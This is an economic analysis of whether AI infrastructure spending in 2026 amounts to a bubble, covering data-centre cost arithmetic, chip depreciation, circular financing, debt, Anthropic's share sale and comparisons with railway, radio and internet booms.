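An owner of a data centre has to recover the original outlay, earn a return on it and pay the running costs. The first two work like a mortgage, with equal payments that cover both interest and principal:

yearly payment = outlay × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the required return and n is the number of years that the equipment lasts.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion. Servers and networking equipment, including the AI chips, account for $65 billion, which is about their share of Alphabet's technical spending. The other $35 billion goes on buildings and power supply that last 20 years. Electricity, staff and repairs cost $5 billion a year, and investors want 10 per cent. With servers that last six years, the payment on the servers is

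$65 billion × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1⁻⁶) ≈ $14.9 billion a year

The total for different server lives, in billions of dollars and with rounding, is:

| Life of the servers | Servers | Buildings | Running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| 4 years | 20.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 29.6 |
| 5 years | 17.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 26.3 |
| 6 years | 14.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 24.0 |

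If the chips last three years instead of six, the owner needs almost 50 per cent more revenue each year. The return investors require has a smaller effect. With a six-year life, raising it from 10 to 15 per cent increases the revenue needed each year from $24.0 billion to $27.8 billion.

A short server life also makes delays more expensive. If the power connection arrives a year late and the servers sit idle, the owner has to recover their cost over the remaining years. That raises the yearly payment on the servers by about a quarter if they last six years, and by more than half, to $41 billion, if they last three.

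On these assumptions, the four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 alone would require between $175 billion and $257 billion of revenue a year. This is an upper estimate because it treats all of that spending as AI spending, but their spending in 2027 will require additional revenue.

### The dispute over how long chips last

When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the server's expected life, and each year's share is called depreciation. A longer expected life means less depreciation each year and higher reported profit. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment, but nobody has run today's AI chips that long, so companies have to guess how long they will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

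Alphabet's annual depreciation depends heavily on how long it assumes its equipment will last. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and if 65 per cent of that was for servers and networking, the equipment cost about $33 billion. Depreciation on that equipment would be $5.6 billion a year over six years, or $11.1 billion a year over three.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating profits by assuming that their chips will stay useful for too long. Chip makers release better chips every year or so, and an older chip that still works may cost more in electricity than its output is worth. The companies' defenders reply that once newer chips take over the training of models, companies can use the old ones for easier work, such as answering simple questions.

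Computing capacity is currently so scarce that owners can find a use for almost any hardware, which favours the defenders of longer lives. Damodaran lists the shortage among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The longer lives will be properly tested when supply catches up, and by then the companies will already have reported several years of profits based on them.

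Changing the estimate of how long chips will last doesn't change how much cash a company has. If a company assumes six years and its chips last only three, it has reported their cost too late and must eventually record the rest at once. It also has to buy new chips sooner than shareholders expected.

### J.P. Morgan's $650 billion

In November 2025, J.P. Morgan's strategists estimated that the world would spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years. A 10 per cent return on that investment could require $650 billion in annual revenue. J.P. Morgan Asset Management compares this to $35 a month from every iPhone user. According to Aigazine, the $650 billion would have to come in every year for ever.

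The $650 billion figure looks low, although it is widely quoted as an alarmingly high hurdle. It amounts to 13 cents a year for every dollar invested. After the 10-cent return, 3 cents are left to run the data centres and replace the chips. The $100 billion data centre needed 24 cents per dollar, even with a six-year life. For 13 cents to be enough, the equipment would have to last about 15 years and cost nothing to run. The $650 billion makes more sense as income after running costs and replacements than as sales.

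Suppose instead that companies spend $1 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030, in the same proportions as the $100 billion data centre. They would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue in 2030 if the chips last six years, and $1.1 trillion if they last three. The shorter life gives a lower figure for 2030 only because the chips from 2026 and 2027 would already be scrap, and should have repaid their cost in earlier years.

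At the end of 2026 the two leading labs were nowhere near these amounts. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $67 billion, and OpenAI's run rate adds $50 billion:

| Target for the end of 2030 | Labs' combined $117 billion as a share of it | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $650 billion | 18% | 54% |
| $1.2 trillion | 10% | 79% |

These rates are very high to sustain for four years, but Anthropic grew by 45 per cent in three months, a quarter Mowshowitz considered disappointing. The companies have spent only a fraction of the $5 trillion so far, so it is too early to expect revenue to match the full target.

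The $117 billion leaves out a good deal of AI revenue, including what Google and Meta earn by using AI to sell more advertising and what cloud companies earn by renting computing to thousands of other firms. But data-centre owners receive only part of what the labs take in. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If that proportion still holds, about $32 billion of its $67 billion goes to data-centre owners.

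### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the labs' money comes from the companies that sell them computing. The technology blog of the IEEE Communications Society, an engineers' group, describes how a cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's computing, and the cloud company records the sale as revenue. Microsoft has this relationship with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have it with Anthropic. Critics call it circular financing.

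Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and it holds shares in the lab in return. If those shares are worth $10 billion, the profit is real. If the lab fails, the chip maker has lost the $3 billion it spent making the chips, and the investors who valued it on that $7 billion of profit have paid too much.

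Arrangements like this are common in business. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, and this raises little concern as long as the buyers can repay. But if a customer fails, the supplier loses its investment as well as the customer's business. These arrangements also make it harder for outsiders to tell how much demand comes from users.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies that make chips or sell computing had bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the public one. The buyers were Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

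Even so, $26 billion is only 4 per cent of the $630 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. It is also less than six months of Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses that use its models. Circular financing therefore can't explain most of Anthropic's sales. The spending commitments are a bigger worry, because the two labs have together promised their suppliers about $1.4 trillion, roughly 12 times their combined annual revenue at late-2026 rates. Anthropic can't cancel 70 per cent of its contracts by value, so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. Suppliers are relying on these promises as they build, but a lab that ran short of money would probably have to renegotiate, even if the contracts don't allow it.

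### From cash to debt

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid for their data centres with money from advertising, online shopping and cloud services, but they now rely more on borrowing. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, emphasised this change in June 2026, and Bernstein is also concerned about it.

J.P. Morgan's forecasts show the same shift. In November 2025 its strategists expected about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds, the debt of borrowers considered unlikely to default, to help pay for data centres over five years (Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025)). By June 2026 the forecast had risen to more than $2.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The bank had also raised its estimate of total AI spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, and Fortune (2026) reports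 that it expected $4.1 trillion to come from debt of all kinds. Coinlive reports that loans were covering 85 per cent of project costs on average.

Debt changes who bears the losses. If an owner pays for a $100 million data centre in cash and its value falls by a fifth, the owner is $20 million poorer. If a lender provided $85 million, the fall wipes out the owner's $15 million and leaves the lender $5 million short. The lender may then seize the chips and sell them, which pushes down the value of other companies' chips. Loans can also outlast the chips they paid for. If a company takes out a ten-year loan to buy chips that last five years, and repays it in equal parts, it still owes half the money when the chips stop earning revenue.

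Some borrowing doesn't appear in a company's capital expenditure. Meta has committed to paying about $8 billion, or 20 per cent, of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion. This makes Meta's own spending look smaller, but it has promised to rent the buildings when they open in 2028 and 2029.

Optimists answer that the borrowers are some of the most profitable companies in history. J.P. Morgan expects the hyperscalers' businesses to produce more than $900 billion of cash in 2027, which is reassuring about their ability to repay their debts. But it also expects them to spend more than $1.1 trillion on capital projects that year, so on these figures they would still have to find about $200 billion elsewhere.

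S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares capital expenditure with depreciation and finds that companies are building faster, relative to the rate at which their equipment wears out, than at the peak of the internet boom. It also finds that the financing is not yet as fragile as it was then. That judgement about financing was fair in September, but it was weakened a month later, when third-quarter accounts showed that the four hyperscalers' yearly free cash flow had fallen by 59 per cent in a single quarter.

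### The forecasts of a crash

Several economists have argued that this will end badly, for different reasons. Some of their arguments have aged better than others.

Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argued in October 2025 that AI investment made up a larger share of the American economy than internet investment had in the 1990s. Spending has risen sharply since then, so the gap would be even wider today. A downturn could therefore do a lot of damage, but an investment this large can still pay off.

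Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in July 2025 that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued relative to expected profits than the ten largest had been during the internet bubble. His warning looks weaker now, because profit forecasts have since risen much faster than prices.

The economist Servaas Storm argued in 2025 that language models were running out of room to improve and that their sellers would never earn enough to cover the cost of the data centres. He was wrong about the limits to improvement, but the sellers may still fail to cover that cost, because better models need more computing and competition can force labs to sell them cheaply.

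Capital Economics suggests that the bubble may be in companies' earnings, and expects it to start bursting in 2027. On this view, share prices look reasonable compared with profits, but the profits won't last. This argument accounts for the evidence that undermined Slok's.

Accounting rules can produce such profits. Suppose that each year a chip maker spends $20 billion making chips and sells them all for $60 billion to a cloud company, which spreads the cost of each year's purchase over six years. To isolate the effect, suppose no user ever pays for anything.

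| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's profit | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cloud company's depreciation | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Combined profit | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The two companies together report $60 billion of profit in the first three years, although they earn nothing from users. An investor who looked only at those years could think their shares were cheap. If the cloud company stopped buying chips after year three, the chip maker's profit would disappear, and the cloud company would still have $30 billion of depreciation in year four.

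In reality users do pay, and their payments are rising fast. The example shows that a spending boom raises reported profits early and lowers them later, so the low price-earnings ratios of late 2026 are weaker evidence against a bubble than they seem. It doesn't show that users will pay too little. Capital Economics could be right about earnings but wrong about 2027, since the hyperscalers have already said they will spend more that year.

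### Azhar's gauges

Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter *Exponential View*, proposed in September 2025 that people watch five gauges together instead of arguing from one alarming number. He concluded at the time that AI was a boom and not yet a bubble. With figures from late 2026, his gauges give a more mixed picture:

| Gauge | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Investment compared with the size of the economy | The four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 equal about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, though they build some of it abroad |
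| Investment compared with AI revenue | About six times the two leading labs' combined annual rate |
| Growth of revenue | Anthropic up 45 per cent in the third quarter; OpenAI flat in October and November |
| Share prices compared with profits | The S&P 500's forward ratio is below its ten-year average |
| Quality of funding | Free cash flow down 70 per cent in a year, and more debt |

Of these measures, funding has worsened most clearly. Revenue growth is still the best argument against a bubble, but it now depends heavily on Anthropic. The ratio of investment to revenue is less alarming than it looks because it leaves out the hyperscalers' own AI revenue, and companies build data centres years before they are fully used.

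### Who keeps the money when customers can switch

Fast revenue growth across the industry doesn't guarantee profits for any one company. Events in late 2026 suggest that customers switch providers easily and that a lab can lose its lead with one poor release, which makes such a lead worth little to a long-term investor. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI gained market share. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked, and the company's revenue stopped growing. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was gaining share, according to figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

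Open models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. The best come from China. Any cloud company can offer the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Damodaran reports that some of Anthropic's business customers moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter. Amazon released its own open model in early December.

Anthropic has little protection against a price war. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent in the third quarter, so charging 11 per cent less for the same work would have wiped out its adjusted profit. Lower prices might bring in more work, but that would need more computing.

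Anthropic argues that companies which build Claude into their daily operations will find it hard to leave. The number of its customers spending over $1 million a year rose from fewer than 100 to 1,900 in a year, which at least shows that businesses are willing to depend on it. Damodaran thinks nobody has fully tested these customers' loyalty, and that they may cut back in a recession. Anthropic also gets a quarter of its revenue from five customers, so losing one of them would noticeably reduce its sales.

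If customers keep switching, most of the gains could go to users, as they did when a rival drove down the price of the bookkeeping program. Data centre owners might do better than the labs, because their machines can run whichever model customers choose.

### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Investors had to weigh all these uncertainties when Anthropic sold shares to the public. In October, Wall Street expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic aimed for at most $1.4 trillion. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above its planned range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $93.5 billion, part of which went to existing owners who sold shares.

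Anthropic's shares closed their first day up 17 per cent, the Associated Press reported. They fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune, but by 4 December they had risen 45 per cent from that price to about $120, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion. Its long-term prospects can hardly have changed that much in two weeks. The public sale covered only about 6 per cent of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the price for all of it.

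Before the sale, Damodaran estimated Anthropic's value at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly what it then sold for. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on his valuation, gives his main assumptions, which are that revenue will be close to $1 trillion in 2036 and that a little over 27 per cent of it will be operating profit. To reach that level from about $60 billion, revenue would have to grow by 32 per cent a year for ten years. Damodaran's worst case for 2036 revenue is $200 billion, which still means growth of 13 per cent a year, and his best case is $1.5 trillion.

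Amazon thinks its cloud division can reach $1 trillion of revenue within five to ten years. This forecast and the one for Anthropic could both be right, partly because some of the same money would count toward both. If Anthropic kept spending half its revenue on computing, much of its $1 trillion would go to companies like Amazon.

A shorter calculation needs no forecast for 2036. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, uses three inputs:

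value = revenue in 2028 × profit margin × price investors pay per dollar of profit

At the December value of $2.2 trillion, the revenue that Anthropic would need in 2028 is:

| Profit margin | $20 per dollar of profit | $30 | $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $733 billion | $489 billion | $367 billion |
| 25% | $440 billion | $293 billion | $220 billion |
| 35% | $314 billion | $210 billion | $157 billion |

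Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year. That would have to more than double by 2028 to reach the figure in the table's most generous cell, and more than quadruple to reach the one in the middle cell. At those revenues, the company would be worth in 2028 only what it costs now. A buyer who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would need revenue to be about a fifth higher still.

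Ludovic Phalippou, who studies private investment, thinks such exercises are pointless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. He is right that these calculations can't establish what Anthropic is worth, but buyers can still use them to see what they have to believe to justify the price. Anyone who thinks revenue of $300 billion in 2028 is absurd has a good reason not to pay $120 a share.

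*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates the return for an investor who buys Anthropic shares at a $2 trillion valuation and holds them for ten years. The return depends heavily on revenue over the next year. If the third-quarter slowdown continues, that revenue will be about $82 billion, and the investor will earn between 2.2 and 4.5 per cent a year even if Anthropic then grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade. American government bonds pay about 5 per cent with far less risk. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, which matches the slowest growth rate that Cape Fear Advisors measured in the prospectus, the investor will earn between 11.4 and 13.9 per cent a year. Anthropic has published too few quarters of results to show which is more likely.

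## Comparisons with earlier technology booms

With so few accounts to go on, people often turn to history, usually to railways and the internet, two useful technologies that cost many investors a fortune. These booms are famous partly because they ended badly, so to learn what makes a bubble likely, we also need to look at new technologies that never had one.

### Fifty-eight inventions and four factors

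In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch study 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They include innovations without a bubble so they can check whether traits common among those with bubbles are just as common among the rest. In their analogy, even if Triple Crown winners ate mostly oats, a trainer can't credit the oats if the horses that came last ate mostly oats too.

For each innovation they read old newspapers and business histories, and sometimes reconstructed share prices for companies that no existing index covered. They concluded that four factors make a bubble more likely:

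1. **Uncertainty.** Nobody knows which companies will profit from the technology, or how.
2. **Pure plays.** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology.
3. **Inexperienced investors.** Newcomers are putting in money.
4. **A persuasive story.** Many people come to expect the same future.

A technology's score runs from 0 to 8, and a higher score means a bubble is more likely. Radio and insulin show how the factors work. Both reached the public in the early 1920s, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found booms and busts in radio and no speculation in insulin.

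| | Radio, 1920s | Insulin, 1920s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High: the money might be in broadcasting, radio sets or transmitters | Low: doctors knew which patients needed it | High: the money might be in chips, cloud computing, models or applications |
| Pure plays | Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and others | Almost none: the main American maker, Eli Lilly, was a family firm with many other drugs | Nvidia, and Anthropic since November |
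| Inexperienced investors | Many, in a rising market | Few had any way to invest | Disputed |
| Story | Anyone with a set could hear the opera at home | Dying children recovered | Machines will do most human work |

Insulin had as good a story as any invention of the century, but the public had no easy way to bet on it.

Electric arc lamps are an even closer comparison, because the same company's system reached two cities with very different markets for shares. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879. Rich local businessmen funded his company and mostly kept their shares, which would have been hard to sell anyway because Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. The London exchange listed almost any company whose shares people wanted to trade, and buyers had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months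 of 1882. In mid-May, shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then tried their model on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), an announcement from their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business, claims that the four conditions helped "in every instance". The book itself claims only that the factors change the odds of a bubble, and it discusses technologies that had no bubble even though the model predicted one.

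The model is also partly circular. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if many novices took part and an identifiable story went with it. Those are two of their four factors, so the factors are bound to fit bubbles fairly well. Their evidence is more convincing on why some technologies have a boom and bust at all, because a boom and bust can be identified from prices without judging who was buying.

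### What public share sales change

In October 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant applied the framework to AI in WIRED's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All* and scored it 8 out of 8. The leading labs were still private then, so small investors had to bet on AI through companies such as Nvidia. By June 2026, SpaceX and the labs were preparing to list, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) called the planned share sales the most concentrated burst of capital-raising since the peak of the internet boom. Anthropic's share sale in November gave the public a much purer bet on AI models.

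That makes AI fit the second factor better than it did when Merchant wrote. Short selling of newly listed shares may offer only limited protection against overpricing, because the bubble in electric lighting formed in London even though traders there could sell short. The hyperscalers still aren't pure plays, since they also earn money from advertising, shopping and office software.

Uncertainty has fallen a little. Anthropic's prospectus showed that an AI lab can bring in billions of dollars a quarter, which few people could have been sure of in 2023. But it's still unclear who will keep the profits. Telephone investors faced less of this uncertainty after the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's broad patents, and no AI lab has comparable protection.

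Inexperience is the hardest factor to judge. Goldfarb and Kirsch count seasoned investors as novices if they are new to a kind of asset and overestimate how similar it is to what they know. Nobody has long experience of valuing AI labs, so by that definition the factor is present. But the same would be true of almost any new industry, so the factor couldn't distinguish bubbles from other new industries. If the four factors count equally and AI scores zero on inexperience, its total drops from 8 to 6, which is still high.

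### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1846, Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new railway. Companies abandoned roughly a third of it and built some 6,200 miles, more than half the length of Britain's network today. At the peak in 1847 they spent about 7 per cent of national income on construction. The four hyperscalers plan to spend the equivalent of about 2.4 per cent of American GDP in 2026, so Britain's railway spending was almost three times as large relative to its economy.

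Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850, leaving them about a third below their starting price. This meets even the strict definition of a bubble that Goetzmann and colleagues use.

Many shareholders still owed money on their shares when prices fell. A company typically sold its shares for a small deposit and demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. A shopkeeper who bought 50 shares of £20 each with a deposit of £2 per share would have paid £100 and owed another £900. If she had counted on selling before the calls came, she now had to find the money or sell to anyone who would take over the debt. Thousands of people were in this position at once, and their selling pushed prices down further. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who held shares in the York and North Midland Railway,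 wrote in 1849 that they had originally cost £50, had risen to £120 and were down to £20.

Passengers and freight customers could use each railway line as soon as it opened, whether or not investors had recovered. The number of journeys roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850. Companies had to replace the iron rails as they wore out, but many of the embankments, bridges and tunnels are still in use.

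Railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did, because companies had already won approval, signed contracts and started digging. The hyperscalers' plans to spend more in 2027 are therefore weak evidence that AI share prices have further to rise.

### The internet and fibre-optic boom

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, closed at 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape went public. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, it peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and was down to 1,185 by September 2002. The 77 per cent fall erased $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index didn't regain its peak until January 2018.

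eToys, an online toy shop, was an extreme case. At $86 a share it was worth $7.7 billion, about a third more than the toy chain Toys "R" Us, which took as much money in a day as eToys did in the whole of 1999. Investors were paying more than 250 dollars for each dollar of yearly sales. The shares later fell to 9 cents, and eToys closed in March 2001. Anthropic's value in early December 2026 was about 33 times its annualised sales. That is a very high price for a company of its size, but far from what people paid for eToys.

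Telecommunications companies spent much more than the online shops, mostly on fibre-optic cable. They relied on a claim, widely repeated in the late 1990s, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. The two rates look similar enough in a sales presentation, but over three years they give

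2^(1095/100) ≈ 1,980 times the traffic, against 2³ = 8 times

A company that built for the first figure would have had almost 250 times the capacity it needed. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down one fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By about 2001, companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground.

Global Crossing laid cables under the Atlantic and Pacific and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing assets of about $22 billion. Its shareholders lost everything and its lenders lost most of what they were owed. In 2003, a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of the reorganised business. At that price, the whole business was worth about $400 million, less than 2 per cent of the assets it had listed.

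The new owners could charge low prices and still make a profit because they had paid so little for the cables. Cheap capacity helped video services such as YouTube, which started in 2005, and later the cloud companies that now build AI data centres. Much of the fibre had gone unused for five to ten years.

Most fibre was unused when the telecoms boom ended, whereas computing capacity for AI was scarce in late 2026. That scarcity could disappear quickly if customers cut back just as new data centres open.

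### What a bubble leaves behind

Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in the radio company RCA cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Adjusted for dividends, the share price didn't regain its peak until the 1960s, and by then RCA made most of its money from television. Beanie Babies, a line of plush toys, boomed in the late 1990s. Some sold for $5,000 in 1998, and most now sell for about $10.

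At the peak, people who bought RCA shares went on to lose 97 per cent of their money, and those who bought a $5,000 toy lost nearly everything. The toy craze left little besides the toys, but radio gave the public a new source of news and entertainment.

Some economists argue that bubbles like radio's can be worth having. In *The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter from their history of bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner give three ways a bubble can be useful. It can encourage people to start companies, it can lead to new technology that others build on, and it can pay for projects that a well-functioning market would not fund to the same extent.

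Morck (2021) explains why such projects might be worth funding. Corporate research earns society several times what it earns the company doing it, so companies do too little of it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and produces benefits worth $150 million, of which the company keeps $30 million. Sensible investors would not fund it, but investors in a mania would, losing $70 million and leaving everyone else $120 million better off, for a net gain of $50 million. Morck suggests that societies prone to manias may do better in the long run even though individual investors lose money.

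Similar arithmetic could apply to AI if its inventors keep as small a share of the gains as Nordhaus estimated for earlier innovators. But the argument holds only if the benefits exceed the cost, which a mania does not guarantee. It also leaves out damage from the crash. After London's lighting bubble, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and Goldfarb and Kirsch say London stayed dark well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris were already lit.

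The productive-bubble argument is weaker for AI because so much of the money goes on chips. Fibre that waits five years for customers still has most of its life ahead of it, while a chip may already be obsolete. Take the $100 billion data centre from the section on company accounts, with $65 billion of servers and $35 billion of buildings and power supply that last 20 years. Compare it with $100 billion of cable that lasts 25 years, and assume that everything loses value evenly over its life:

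| Years unused after a crash | Cable | Data centre, servers last 6 years | Data centre, servers last 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $92 billion | $75 billion | $53 billion |
| 5 | $80 billion | $37 billion | $26 billion |
| 10 | $60 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |

After ten years the cable has kept 60 per cent of its value, while the data centre has kept less than a fifth, all of it in buildings and power connections. The chips could still be used after a crash, though, because a buyer who gets them for a tenth of their original cost can run them profitably at prices that would have ruined the first owner, as happened with Global Crossing's cables. The public would benefit for a few years, but someone would soon have to pay for new chips.

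Booms also leave behind people with new skills. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, recalls art-school and humanities dropouts who learned to program during the internet boom. When the boom ended, offices and servers in the San Francisco area became cheap, and for a while these people built what they found useful or enjoyable without investors pressing them to grow. An AI crash would also leave trained engineers, along with the models, including many that anyone can download. Models don't wear out, and they soon lose value only if someone keeps paying to train better ones.

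### Share prices in bars

Krugman looks for signs of a bubble in popular culture. He remembers bars showing the business channel CNBC instead of sport in the late 1990s, and television programmes about buying and reselling houses during the housing boom. He sees no such obsession with AI shares. He says large, established companies are doing most of the investing, rather than "the little guy in the street".

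That is a real difference, but televisions in bars may be poor evidence of who is investing, because people who trade on their phones don't need them. Investment records would be better, and Goldfarb and Kirsch have some for the internet boom. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 per cent of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 per cent by 2000. Customers of the online broker E*Trade were more than seven times as likely to invest with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. Equivalent figures for AI would allow a proper test of Krugman's impression.

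Newspapers can also spread a story. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and coverage focused more on experts and political leaders, linked AI more closely to danger and described it in more human terms. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) studied British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and also found many warnings of danger.

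This coverage wasn't simply promotional, but a warning that AI could take over the world also implies to investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Both studies describe what journalists wrote, and neither shows that the coverage made anyone buy shares. Much of the rise in attention would have happened anyway, because a remarkable new product had just come out.

*New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026) announces a study from London Business School and Cambridge that uses press coverage to estimate the probability of a bubble. The researchers used language models to score some 796,000 articles from *The Economist* for signs of speculation; about 468,000 of the articles discussed financial markets. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the method put the probability of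 an AI bubble at 97 per cent in September 2026, compared with 94 per cent for the period before the internet crash.

The 97 per cent estimate comes from one of three models. The other two give about 40 per cent, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news summary. All three learned from only 22 past bubbles, and the gap between their estimates shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model. The researchers also found that journalists constantly warn of bubbles that never arrive. A high probability of being in a bubble does not mean that the bubble is bursting, although both headlines suggest it does.

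### The bubble that was deflating in 2024

In the summer of 2024, Widder and Hicks argued in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (later republished by Harvard's Ash Center) that the boom had reached a turning point. They wrote that investors at Sequoia Capital were asking where the revenue was, and that language models often lowered productivity and made confident errors that nobody knew how to fix. They added that higher interest rates had ended the supply of easy money and that AI companies faced lawsuits over the material they had trained on.

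The argument about money has held up worst. By February 2026, Anthropic had raised another $30 billion and reported annualized revenue of $14 billion, while OpenAI said it had taken in about $20 billion in 2025 (Evans, 2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in more than that in three months. Sequoia's question still matters, though, because spending has grown along with revenue. In June 2024, David Cahn of Sequoia estimated that the industry needed $600 billion in yearly revenue to justify its spending. The two leading labs' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was about a fifth of that, and the target has since risen.

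Widder and Hicks based their argument about productivity on a survey in which 77 per cent of employees said AI had increased their workload. A year later, METR's first trial found a slowdown, which was better evidence for their argument, but the follow-up suggested a speedup. The agents that rewrote Bun also did work no model could have done in 2024. Language models still make confident errors, but many users have found tasks where a computer can catch those errors.

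The essay's title refers to hype, which can fade while share prices rise. Americans are about as worried about AI as they were in 2023, and young adults are much more worried. Widder and Hicks have a case if they meant only that the public was becoming harder to impress. But they also wrote that investors were losing confidence, and investors then invested far more than before.

The evidence from share prices is less one-sided. Nvidia's shares traded at roughly $100 to $135 in the summer of 2024 and reached $243.37 in early October 2026. By early December they were 43 per cent below that peak, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026), or about $139. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) links the fall of nearly 8 per cent on 4 December to reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and that Nvidia might file its quarterly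 accounts late. Someone who sold Nvidia after reading the essay would have missed a large gain, but most of that gain has since disappeared.

This doesn't make the forecast right, because Widder and Hicks described a deflation already under way, and a fall that starts two years later, after revenue has multiplied, has different causes. In September 2026, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some economists again thought the bubble was losing air, a claim that will eventually be right if it is repeated every year.

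The best-known early warning of the internet boom had a similar history. Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before the crash. Markets fell briefly and then soared, according to The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 when he spoke, and in 2002 it fell below that level. He was right about prices in the end, but anyone who acted on the speech would have waited almost six years to see it. The Economic Historian also suggests that investors start to ignore such warnings once they become routine.

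### Why a few famous booms are a poor guide

People who compare AI with earlier booms tend to know the same handful of examples. Suppose someone can name five technology booms and all five crashed. Even if these were a random sample, the true crash rate could be anywhere from 48 to 100 per cent.

The earlier booms that people compare with AI aren't a random sample, because booms that crashed are easier to remember. Greenwood and colleagues found that about half of the booms in American industries crashed. If 20 out of 40 booms crashed, and people remember 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, they will remember 16 that crashed and 4 that didn't. The crash rate will then seem to be 80 per cent instead of 50.

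Looking only at technologies that became foundational makes busts seem harmless, because it leaves out those that attracted investors and then failed. EconoFact is right that earlier technologies went through busts even when they became foundational, but such examples can also make a bust look like a necessary stage. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no boom and bust in polyester or the laser.

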